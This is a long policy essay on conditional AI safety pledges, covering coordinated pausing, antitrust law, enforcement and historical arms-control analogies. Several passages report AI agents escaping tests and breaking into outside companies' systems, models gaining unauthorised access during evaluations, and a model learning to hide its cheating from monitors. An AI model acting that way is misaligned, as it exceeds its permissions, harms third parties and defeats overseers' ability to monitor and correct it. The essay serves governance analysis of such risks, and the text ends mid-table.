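Another result suggests using several triggers instead of one. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which groups also had to reach an intermediate target by the middle of the game, which modestly improved their chances of reaching the final one. Anthropic similarly suggests earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter duties, for its research threshold. In a training pledge, developers could have to share the evidence and admit more evaluators after a first failed test, and start the training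 practice itself after a second.

### What did "coordinated pausing" propose?

Under the scheme Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, a dangerous test result at one company would lead all the participating companies to pause until their models were safe enough. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though the experts would have found it harder to agree on how dangerous those capabilities had to be.

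Developers would pause training and also restrict access to similar models already in use. They could do this only if they had never let anyone download their frontier models. During the investigation, the developer would isolate the model, find out why it failed, try to fix it and add controls, preferably with an outside body overseeing the work. The standard for restarting could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause, with harder and more varied tests.

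The four versions differ mainly in who holds the power.

| Version | Who tells the other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Anyone who publishes the results | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each developer |
| Agreement between developers | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
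| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett liked the voluntary version least. They found the shared auditor particularly promising as a balance between what would help and what companies might accept. They thought the law should eventually require pauses. They also admitted that a company could break a contract and pay the penalty.

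They wrote mainly about dangerous capabilities but expected much of the proposal to apply to tests of alignment. For scheming, the investigation would be the hardest step. A developer could retrain its model until it passed the test it had failed, but this might only teach the model to hide its scheming better. A model learned to hide its cheating in this way when OpenAI experimented with penalising it for talking about cheating. The developer would need to show why the behaviour arose, and the evaluators would need new tests before they let work resume.

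A trigger for a training practice can be more sensitive than one for a pause, because a false alarm would do less harm. Alaga and Schuett estimate that a pause could cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars in revenue. Developers would lose little if a false alarm made them stop penalising models for talking about cheating. But they also have little reason to wait for evidence before adopting such an easy practice. Evidence triggers are most useful for practices that would put developers at a large disadvantage, such as keeping models' reasoning in words if hidden reasoning becomes much more efficient.

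### Did the incidents of 2026 change anyone's training?

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios. OpenAI isolated its models more strictly, monitored them more closely and began requiring them to pass alignment tests before staff could use them widely.

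OpenAI then announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning on 18 August. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, as it later explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. These pauses resemble the second step of coordinated pausing, in which the developer with the problem stops, but OpenAI decided by itself when to resume.

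No rival appears to have taken the third step, pausing because of OpenAI's incident, or to have announced a change in how it trains its models, though some may have changed their training privately. Rivals did visibly look for similar problems of their own. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that it had scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The scan missed a fourth incident, from January, which came to light in August while Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

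Whether any of this was scheming depends on the definition. Anthropic judged its models' behaviour to be misaligned but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Axios describes OpenAI's agents as trying to get a higher score on a test, which is closer to cheating than to hiding a long-term aim. OpenAI grades misbehaviour in its internal coding work from 0 to 4 and reserves level 4 for acts that belong to a broader misaligned plan. Only false alarms and artificial tests have reached that level. Level 3 is much more common, with 34 flags for Astra in 54,218 simulated tasks. An agreement triggered at level 3 would therefore have been in force almost all year, while one triggered at level 4 might never have taken effect in that time.

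Suppose five developers had signed an agreement in January 2026. The table shows roughly when different triggers would have put it into force.

| Trigger | When it would have taken effect |
|---|---|
| Covert action in more than 1% of test runs | At once, if older models counted, since OpenAI's o3 had reached 13% in 2025 |
| An outside assessor declines to assess a model | February, with Claude Opus 4.6 |
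| A model breaks into a real outside system | July, or January if Anthropic had noticed its first incident then |
| A model hides its own aims during a real incident | Probably not by early December |

The break-in trigger does best because it would have started the agreement when the industry was most alarmed, and the companies involved admitted what had happened. But a break-in is mainly a reason for better isolation and monitoring, and a developer could fairly ask why it should also give up rewards for shorter reasoning. A more suitable trigger for giving up those rewards would be a serious incident that monitors missed because the model's written reasoning omitted what it was doing. Evaluators could check for the omission by comparing the reasoning with the model's actions.

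The incidents changed people's minds, as an evidence trigger requires. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk, and by September the heads of four rival companies had spoken in favour of a slower pace. But the companies had not agreed beforehand on what such evidence would oblige them to do, so each decided for itself.

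## Could rivals lawfully make such an agreement, and who would enforce it?

If five developers had agreed in January 2026 to change their training after a serious incident, the agreement might have been illegal. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, forbids rivals to agree to compete less, because customers usually end up with higher prices or worse products. A joint safety pledge is an agreement to compete less in at least one respect, and good motives are a weaker defence than most people expect.

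### What the law prohibits

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that American courts apply it in two ways. They judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification.

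Safety may not count as a justification even under the rule of reason. An American engineers' association banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI developers would therefore do better to argue that a shared practice helps competition, for instance by letting customers trust and compare products. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the developers.

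Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, such as those that limit "technical development", and makes them void. But it exempts an agreement that improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place.

The European Commission has allowed rivals to agree on a minimum standard, but has fined others for agreeing not to exceed one. In 1999 it let washing-machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefit. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust any better than the law required. Developers should therefore write a training pledge as a minimum and state that any signatory may do more.

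### Why a joint slowdown is riskier than a training standard

A joint slowdown is an agreement between competitors to release fewer products or release them later, so a court could treat it as a limit on output and condemn it per se. Felstead applies the law to the versions of coordinated pausing. If each developer decides alone to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal contract to pause carries the most legal risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. Notification, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to work, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were.

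The sample pledge on written reasoning is legally safer. Its signatories could still release any model at any time and price, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason. The pledge is most vulnerable in its ban on rewarding shorter reasoning. Shorter reasoning is cheaper to produce, so a plaintiff could argue that the signatories had agreed to keep their costs, and therefore their prices, high. A joint promise never to use hidden reasoning would be riskier still, because rivals would be agreeing not to develop a technology that might save customers a lot of money. The legal risk thus tends to rise with the capability penalty, and that penalty is also the reason a conditional commitment is worth having.

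Some of the penalties that would deter cheating add to the legal risk. A joint decision to cut a rival off from computing power would look much like a boycott, and Alaga and Schuett advise developers to avoid retaliating against companies that don't take part.

### The September lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

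The plaintiffs' evidence is mostly the companies' public statements, especially Amodei's September essay and the endorsements of it by Altman, Musk and Hassabis. Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem, writing that the government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that this statement is part of the case, along with Altman's reply that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption.

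The endorsements were so general that the plaintiffs have difficulty showing what the four men agreed to. A signed assurance contract would remove that difficulty.

Even a weak case can deter a company, because a plaintiff who wins under the Sherman Act collects three times the loss. If a slowdown made ten million $20-a-month subscriptions worth 10% less for six months, the loss would be $120 million and the award would be $360 million. Felstead adds that state attorneys general can sue whatever the federal government decides.

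### Can developers promise separately?

The simplest way for developers to avoid an illegal agreement is to make their commitments independently. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers each commit to pausing without discussing it with one another, and let an auditor pass on news of failed tests. Committing independently works for unconditional promises, such as Anthropic's decision to admit embedded evaluators. It works less well for promises that depend on what rivals do, because such a promise is itself an offer to make an agreement.

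American regulators have acted against public offers of this kind. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers. Its chief executive had told analysts on a public call that Valassis would stop pursuing its only major rival's customers if the rival showed similar restraint, and would otherwise return to a price war. The FTC treated the offer as unlawful without alleging that the rival had accepted it. A chief executive who announces "we will slow down if our rivals do" is making the same kind of conditional offer, although a court may treat an offer about safety training differently from one about prices.

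Standards bodies are a more promising route. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, one antitrust expert thought that such a body could deal with safety concerns under existing law. Another warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. A training standard would be easiest to defend if outsiders helped write it and companies could choose whether to follow it, but a voluntary standard does little for a developer that will adopt the practice only if its rivals do. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

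### Asking the government first

Developers could also show their agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to challenge the agreement. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Just Security argues that these procedures, which often take months, are too slow for urgent research. That matters less for a training pledge, which rivals would need months to negotiate anyway. A bigger drawback is that a favourable letter doesn't stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing.

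The developers could make their pledge conditional on approval. The duties in the sample pledge might begin 30 days after the fifth signature or the arrival of a favourable letter, whichever came later, so nobody would be bound if approval were refused. A lawyer would have to check that even signing such a text was legally safe.

General guidance would help more companies at once, but the United States currently has little. In December 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked the public what should replace them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The International Center for Law & Economics pointed to a joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, which covered only models that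 were already public. Fear of antitrust law may explain that limit, although companies have other good reasons to keep unreleased models from a competitor.

Most of the Chamber's experts wanted guidance of this kind and opposed a special exemption. One argued that agencies can withdraw outdated guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law. The expert also warned against letting agencies accept less competition in exchange for safety, because people might then seek the same treatment for other social goals.

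### Exemptions and legal duties

Congress has considered a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies. In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed a bill that would let the companies share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill at one stage, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Neither measure appears to have become law by early December. Even if one did, an exemption for sharing threat information would not cover a joint rule on training, let alone a slowdown.

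The companies have asked for more than that. They approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration accused them of trying to keep competitors out. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Critics of big companies share his doubts. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks.

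Asking for both may be sincere, since a company that expects Congress to take years might want to coordinate in the meantime. But an exemption would immediately remove a protection for customers, while the safety benefit would depend on what the companies agreed to do.

Felstead considers a legal duty the cleanest solution, but the least likely in the near term. If a law required every frontier developer to stop at a specified threshold, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. Amodei's November proposals would have this effect. Informal encouragement from officials would not give developers the same protection, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had known about it and approved it.

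### What would hold a developer to its word?

A pledge must also be lawful to be enforceable. A developer that broke an illegal contract could argue in court that the contract was void, and it would probably owe its rivals nothing. The table compares five ways to bind a developer to a lawful pledge.

| What binds the developer | Who can act on a breach | What a breach costs | How the developer can get out |
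|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with rivals | The other signatories | Losses they can prove | As the contract allows |
| Deposit | The third party that holds it | The deposit | Wait for the term to end |
| Approval by a board or trust | Directors or trustees | Usually no money | Persuade them |
| Public promise to customers | The FTC and state attorneys general | Often an order first, and fines for breaking the order | Announce a change before making it |
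| Safety framework under California's SB 53 | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Publish a revised framework with reasons |

A contract gives rivals the right to sue, but they would struggle to show how much money they lost because one company broke its promise not to grade its models' reasoning. The people the practice protects would usually have no right to sue. Courts in many countries are also reluctant to order a company to do what it promised. Alaga and Schuett therefore suggest large penalties tied to revenue, with an independent arbitrator to settle disputes.

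American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum set in a contract, including a deposit, if it is far greater than the harm the parties could expect from a breach. A court might well object to the deposit of more than $400 million in the earlier example, since the breach it was meant to deter saved only $100 million. Better inspection would solve the problem more reliably than a bigger deposit, because raising the chance of detection from 25% to 90% would reduce the deposit needed to about $111 million.

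Requiring board or trust approval doesn't penalize a company for changing its mind, but it can slow a hasty decision. Anthropic's Board only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before it changes the safety policy. A stronger rule would require the Trust's consent to leave a pledge. That rule would still depend on trustees being willing to hurt the company, and it would not help if staff broke the pledge without telling the trustees.

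### Can regulators punish a broken promise?

Under American consumer-protection law, a company may not mislead customers about something that matters to their decisions. A developer that advertised a safety practice and secretly dropped it could therefore be liable even if it had signed no agreement. In the best-known example, Facebook settled charges in 2012 that it had broken its privacy promises to users, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

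The FTC confirmed in October that it had demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), but it has not announced any finding. The inquiry could make safety promises more credible, but it could also lead companies to promise less. The wording of promises will matter a lot. "We do not reward our models for shorter reasoning" is either true or false, while OpenAI's statement that it "aims" to avoid strong pressure on reasoning would be very hard to disprove.

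Promises can also gain legal force through negligence suits. Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts often judge whether a company took reasonable care by looking at what similar companies do. If five of six developers had stopped grading reasoning, someone harmed by the sixth developer's model could cite the other five as evidence that it had not taken reasonable care. This could put pressure on a developer that never signed the agreement, which a contract cannot do. But someone has to be harmed first and then show that the missing practice caused the harm.

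California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to making a company's own safety policy binding. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer could put a conditional commitment in its framework, and the state could fine the developer for ignoring the commitment once the condition was met.

Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, identifies two weaknesses in the law. The maximum fine is tiny for a company such as OpenAI, which she values at $730 billion, and companies choose what goes into the framework. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed document to comply with it and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The policy's clauses about competitors therefore appear to fall outside the law. Because the fines are so low, developers could pay hundreds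 of times more under American law for making a safety agreement with rivals than for breaking a safety promise.

### How well have companies kept earlier promises?

In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as outside testing, security and labelling AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies against a rubric, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

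Those figures reflect what companies disclose as much as what they do, since a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. A training pledge would be just as hard to judge from what companies publish.

At the 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish frameworks setting out which risks they would not accept and what they would do about them. Most of the major developers did so, many of them around the Paris summit in February 2025. xAI published a draft that month, made up largely of placeholders, and a fuller version six months late. Lily Stelling and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores were low, ranging from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%. The promise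 had left the content of the frameworks open, and companies did much less about it than about publishing, which anyone could check.

Gallagher's cases from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, show what happened when a framework conflicted with a release. The group looks for violations, so its cases don't show how often companies comply.

- In August 2025 xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.
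- In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.
- The same month, Google released an upgraded "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations after a material gain in performance, but it said that the earlier model's evaluations applied. It added later that it had done further safety checks.

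In all three cases, the company argued that its rule did not cover the model in question, and the company itself decided whether that was right. Strict rules can also distort the measurements that trigger them. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky as saying that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, although Karnofsky did not think the company had given in to it.

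Gallagher models a remedy on financial accounting, where a private board of experts writes the rules, a government agency oversees the board, and no company writes the standards for its own audit. A group of developers could copy part of this without waiting for a law by having their evaluators decide, before a disputed model goes on sale, what the pledge means.

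## What happened when states made restraint conditional on their rivals?

In the disputes over xAI's, OpenAI's and Google's safety rules, each company decided for itself whether its rule applied. Governments have made restraint on warships, nuclear tests and greenhouse gases conditional on their rivals, and they too mostly reserved the right to decide whether their commitments applied.

### Warships and the escalator clauses

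In 1922 the five main naval powers (the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy) agreed in Washington to limit their battleships. In London in 1930, the first three also agreed to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy stayed out of that part, so the three wanted protection in case an outsider built more ships. Article 21, the "escalator clause" (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*), let a party exceed its limits if it believed that an outsider's new ships materially affected its security. That party had to tell the others the size of the increase and the reasons for it, and they could then make a proportionate increase.

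Britain used the clause in July 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its 150,000-ton limit. The United States "very reluctantly" did the same and Japan followed, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936). According to a report in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers, Japan could keep about 28,000 extra tons but did not have enough old destroyers, so it proposed to use submarines for more than half of that tonnage. The clause allowed matching increases only in the type of ship Britain had named, so the Americans suggested that Japan invoke the clause separately for submarines.

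Japan agreed in December, citing national defence and "the present international situation". The clause's only condition was that an outsider had built new ships, which Japan did not mention. American officials accepted this anyway. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records the meeting and includes an attached statement in which the US government recognised Japan's right to be "the sole judge" of its own security. The concession did little harm because the treaty expired that month, but by then the condition no longer restrained anyone.

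### A gun limit that needed everyone

Japan walked out of talks on the next naval treaty in January 1936 after Britain and the United States refused to let it have an equal fleet, according to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. Britain, France and the United States signed the treaty without Japan in March. It capped each battleship at 35,000 tons and required parties to give four months' notice before they began building one.

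The limit on battleship guns in the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps) was close to an assurance contract. Article 4 set it at 14 inches if all five Washington powers agreed to this by 1 April 1937, and at 16 inches otherwise. By early 1937 every Washington power except Japan had agreed, as had Germany and the Soviet Union. Cordell Hull, the US Secretary of State, reported in a telegram that Britain planned to ask Japan whether it wanted to be "the only one opposing" (*The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*). Japan declined on 27 March (Hansard (1937), the record of British parliamentary debates), and the limit rose to 16 inches for everyone.

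The United States tried once more by offering, in a note to the other four powers, to keep to 14-inch guns if they did the same, but this failed (U.S. State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*).

Britain had to order guns for its new battleships before the deadline, so it built five ships with 14-inch guns. American designers had planned turrets that could take 16-inch guns instead, and the United States made the switch. A developer that has to plan a training run before it knows whether a pledge will take effect could likewise protect itself by preparing for both outcomes. This should be much easier to do with a reward setting than it was with a gun turret.

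### The 1938 decision to build bigger

The 1936 treaty also had an escalator clause, Article 25, with a more careful procedure. If a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits, a party could exceed them as far as it thought its security required. Before doing so, it had to tell the other parties exactly what it planned and why. The parties would then spend three months trying to keep the departures as small as possible.

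Reports persisted in early 1938 that Japan was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. On 5 February Britain, France and the United States told Japan that they would resume their "liberty of action" unless it gave explicit assurances that the reports were false (Hansard 1938). Japan refused a week later, arguing that exchanging information about ships would not contribute to fair disarmament unless the total size of fleets was limited (reply reproduced by ibiblio).

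The three governments still lacked proof. France could not confirm the reports and warned its partners about the consequences of a first departure from the treaty, according to the American diplomat Herschel Johnson's telegram, *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*. On 8 March, American Secretary of State Hull (1938) admitted in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship, and suggested citing Japan's silence instead. In a later telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he proposed telling the other parties that Japan's refusal left "no alternative" but to accept the reports.

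The reports were true. Japan had begun building the *Yamato* in November 1937, and the finished ship displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. But a condition that can be met by an outsider's silence is easy to abuse, and an honest outsider may have other reasons to keep its plans private. In an AI pledge, a developer's refusal to admit evaluators could reasonably trigger talks among the signatories, but should not by itself release them from their duties.

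After invoking the clause, the parties disagreed about what should replace the old limit. The United States at first wanted no limit. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* reports that British officials argued that any reasonable limit, "even a high one", was better than none, and that France feared a building race in continental Europe. In May, Hull offered a choice between 45,000 tons and complete freedom for each power (*The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*). On 30 June the three governments signed a protocol that set the limit at 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. Germany signed similar terms with Britain the same day. Britain told the others that it would stop at 40,000 tons for the time being (Hansard).

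### Did the clause save the treaty?

The clause gave Britain and France three months to argue for a new limit, and the United States eventually accepted one. Without such a clause, the three might never have signed a treaty that left Japan free to build what it liked. Still, the clause mostly served to end the treaty in an orderly way. The new limit was the lowest figure the United States would accept, so it restrained the Americans very little, and it lasted 14 months, until Britain renounced the naval treaties at the outbreak of war.

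A procedure like Article 25's would improve escape clauses such as OpenAI's. OpenAI would first have to tell the other developers which safeguard it wanted to relax and by how much, then try to agree with them on a new minimum.

The naval treaties had no inspectors. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of interwar arms agreements, nevertheless concluded that their signatories appeared to have complied. It found no meaningful relationship between supervision and compliance, and suggested that it mattered more whether the parties had negotiated an agreement or had it imposed on them. This is poor evidence that inspection is useless, because the heavily inspected agreements were mostly those imposed on the losers of the First World War, who had the strongest reasons to cheat. The study also overstated compliance. Germany had accepted the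 35,000-ton limit in agreements with Britain, but its battleship *Bismarck* displaced nearly 42,000 tons.

Foreign naval attachés could count battleships but had trouble judging their weight. According to a NavWeaps essay, US naval intelligence still put the *Yamato* at 35,000 tons in October 1942 and did not arrive at 60,000 until February 1944. The parties to the 1938 protocol therefore knew roughly that Japan had exceeded their earlier limit, but not that their new limit was also far too low to match Japan's ships.

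### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to negotiate an end to nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union accepted a week later. According to government records collected by ICAAD, a human rights group, the American moratorium began on 31 October on the understanding that the Soviet Union would also refrain from testing. Britain also stopped testing. The three countries had not signed a test-ban treaty, and no inspectors were in place.

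According to another record held by ICAAD, the United States used the last weeks before the deadline to finish as much of its atmospheric programme as it could. The sample AI pledge might cause a similar rush, because its duties begin 30 days after the fifth signature. A developer could use that time to finish a training run with rewards that it was about to give up.

The Soviet Union tested twice in the first days of November. Eisenhower announced that the tests released the United States from its offer, but said it would not resume testing yet. That decision kept the arrangement going for almost three more years. At the end of 1959 he declared the United States free to resume, and promised to give notice first.

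France, which was developing its own bomb and had promised nothing, tested in February 1960 and three more times by April 1961. The Soviet government had said in 1959 that it would not resume testing unless "the Western powers" did, and whether that included France was debatable. When the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, it cited the French tests among its reasons. But it had waited 18 months after the first French test, and it resumed less than three weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. The French tests were probably more an excuse than a cause. The American and British governments also wanted to test again, and the National Security Archive (2003), an American research institute, attributes the end of the moratorium to pressure on both sides.

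Everyone learned of the Soviet tests at once, but the Soviet Union had prepared for them in secret. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled that Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists in July of the decision to test. President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, according to a chronology held by ICAAD, and the first took place ten days later. This quick reply did not make up for the Soviet head start. The Soviet Union carried out more than 50 tests that autumn, including the largest explosion in history, and Kennedy concluded that he should never again offer a moratorium without inspection. This suggests that evaluators of an AI pledge should look for preparations, such as training code that a developer has written but not yet used.

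In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they still disagreed about how to inspect for them. China and France did not sign, and both tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

### One side stops alone

On 6 August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests until the end of the year and promised to continue the halt if the United States joined it. The Reagan administration declined. It pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests, doubted that it could verify a ban, and wanted to keep testing its own weapons in any case.

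The last reason mattered most, because a conditional promise can't influence a rival that prefers to continue regardless of what the other side does. Gorbachev extended the halt several times and in 1986 let American scientists install seismometers near the main Soviet test site, which partly answered the objection about verification. The United States carried out more than 20 tests in the meantime. In December 1986 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. That test took place on 3 February, and the Soviet Union tested again on 26 February.

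By 1992 the Cold War was over, and Russia and France had suspended testing. Congress passed a law that halted American tests for nine months, allowed a few more until 30 September 1996, and banned them after that unless another country tested. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The law has therefore allowed the United States to resume testing since 1998, but its last nuclear test was in September 1992.

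The United States continued to refrain from testing after its condition for doing so was no longer met, because the government had lost interest in testing. It had carried out over 1,000 tests, more than any other country, and could study its weapons with computer simulations. A world without tests preserved that advantage, much as a joint pledge would preserve the lead of the most advanced AI developer. The law also permitted the United States to resume testing without requiring it, just as the sample AI pledge permits but does not require signatories to suspend their duties after a breach.

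### The test-ban treaty and its 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Britain, China and Russia wanted a rule that would bring in India, Pakistan and Israel. India had already said it would not sign, and it objected to a rule that pressured it to.

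The treaty is still not in force 30 years later. Nine of the 44 are missing:

- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999.
- Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, to put itself in the same position as the United States.

Getting all 44 states to ratify would be hard even if each were very likely to do so. If each state had an independent 98% chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be only 41%. If five developers each had the same 98% chance of committing, the chance that all five would commit would be 90%.

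The treaty has still achieved a good deal. Its members have built a working worldwide network of seismic and other sensors, and only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. Developers could likewise admit evaluators as soon as they sign a pledge, without waiting for the threshold. That would also give hesitant companies some evidence of how intrusive the inspections are.

Restraint on nuclear testing has looked less secure since October 2025, when President Trump wrote that he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Putin then asked officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests and repeated that Russia would test only if others did. In February 2026, American officials accused China of a secret nuclear explosion in June 2020, which China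 denied. The monitoring network had recorded two tremors on the day of the alleged explosion, but they were too small for their cause to be determined. None of the three countries appears to have openly resumed nuclear explosions since.

A country that promises to act "on an equal basis" reverses a matching pledge, because it will do whatever it believes its rivals are doing. This is most dangerous for very small nuclear explosions, which the monitoring network can't reliably detect, so each government has to rely on its own suspicions.

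### Europe's offer to cut emissions further

In March 2007 the European Union promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever others did. It offered to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries committed to "comparable" cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. Of these cases, this one looks most like a company's public promise to do more if its rivals do.

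The EU never moved to the higher target of 30%. It had not set a number for what counted as "comparable", and its own governments would decide whether other countries had done enough. In 2010 ministers from Britain, France and Germany wanted to adopt the 30% target anyway, while Poland and others resisted.

Several other countries had also made their offers conditional. Japan offered a 25% cut if all major economies joined a fair and effective agreement, and Australia offered between 5% and 25% depending on what the rest of the world did. The United States offered a cut of about 17% from its 2005 level, in line with a bill that Congress then failed to pass. So the EU was waiting for countries that were themselves waiting, like the companies in the pause pledges. The offers might have triggered one another if each had specified exactly which pledges it required from others.

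The offer was also too small to influence anyone. The extra ten percentage points of cuts came to roughly 560 million tonnes a year, or about 1% of the world's emissions. Neither the United States nor China would change its energy policy for a reduction of that size.

Meanwhile, the extra cut from 20% to 30% was becoming cheaper. In 2010 the European Commission estimated that the recession had reduced the annual cost of the 20% target from €70 billion to €48 billion, and that a 30% target would cost €81 billion. Emissions from the EU's present members were about 24% below the 1990 level in 2019 and 31% below it in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy. The condition had therefore held back a step that was easier than governments expected. An AI developer could make the same mistake by waiting for its rivals before adopting a safety practice whose cost nobody has measured.

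### How the cases compare

The table compares the cases on the features that matter most for an AI pledge. The "cost of being second" is what a party stood to lose if it held back until a rival had clearly stopped doing so.

| Case | Whose conduct counted | Could others see a breach? | Cost of being second | Who judged the condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 escalator clause | Any outsider | Mostly | Low, since ships took years to build | Each party | All three parties used it in 1936 |
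| 14-inch gun limit | Five powers | Eventually | Weaker guns for the life of a ship | Nobody, as it needed only signatures by a date | One refusal ended it |
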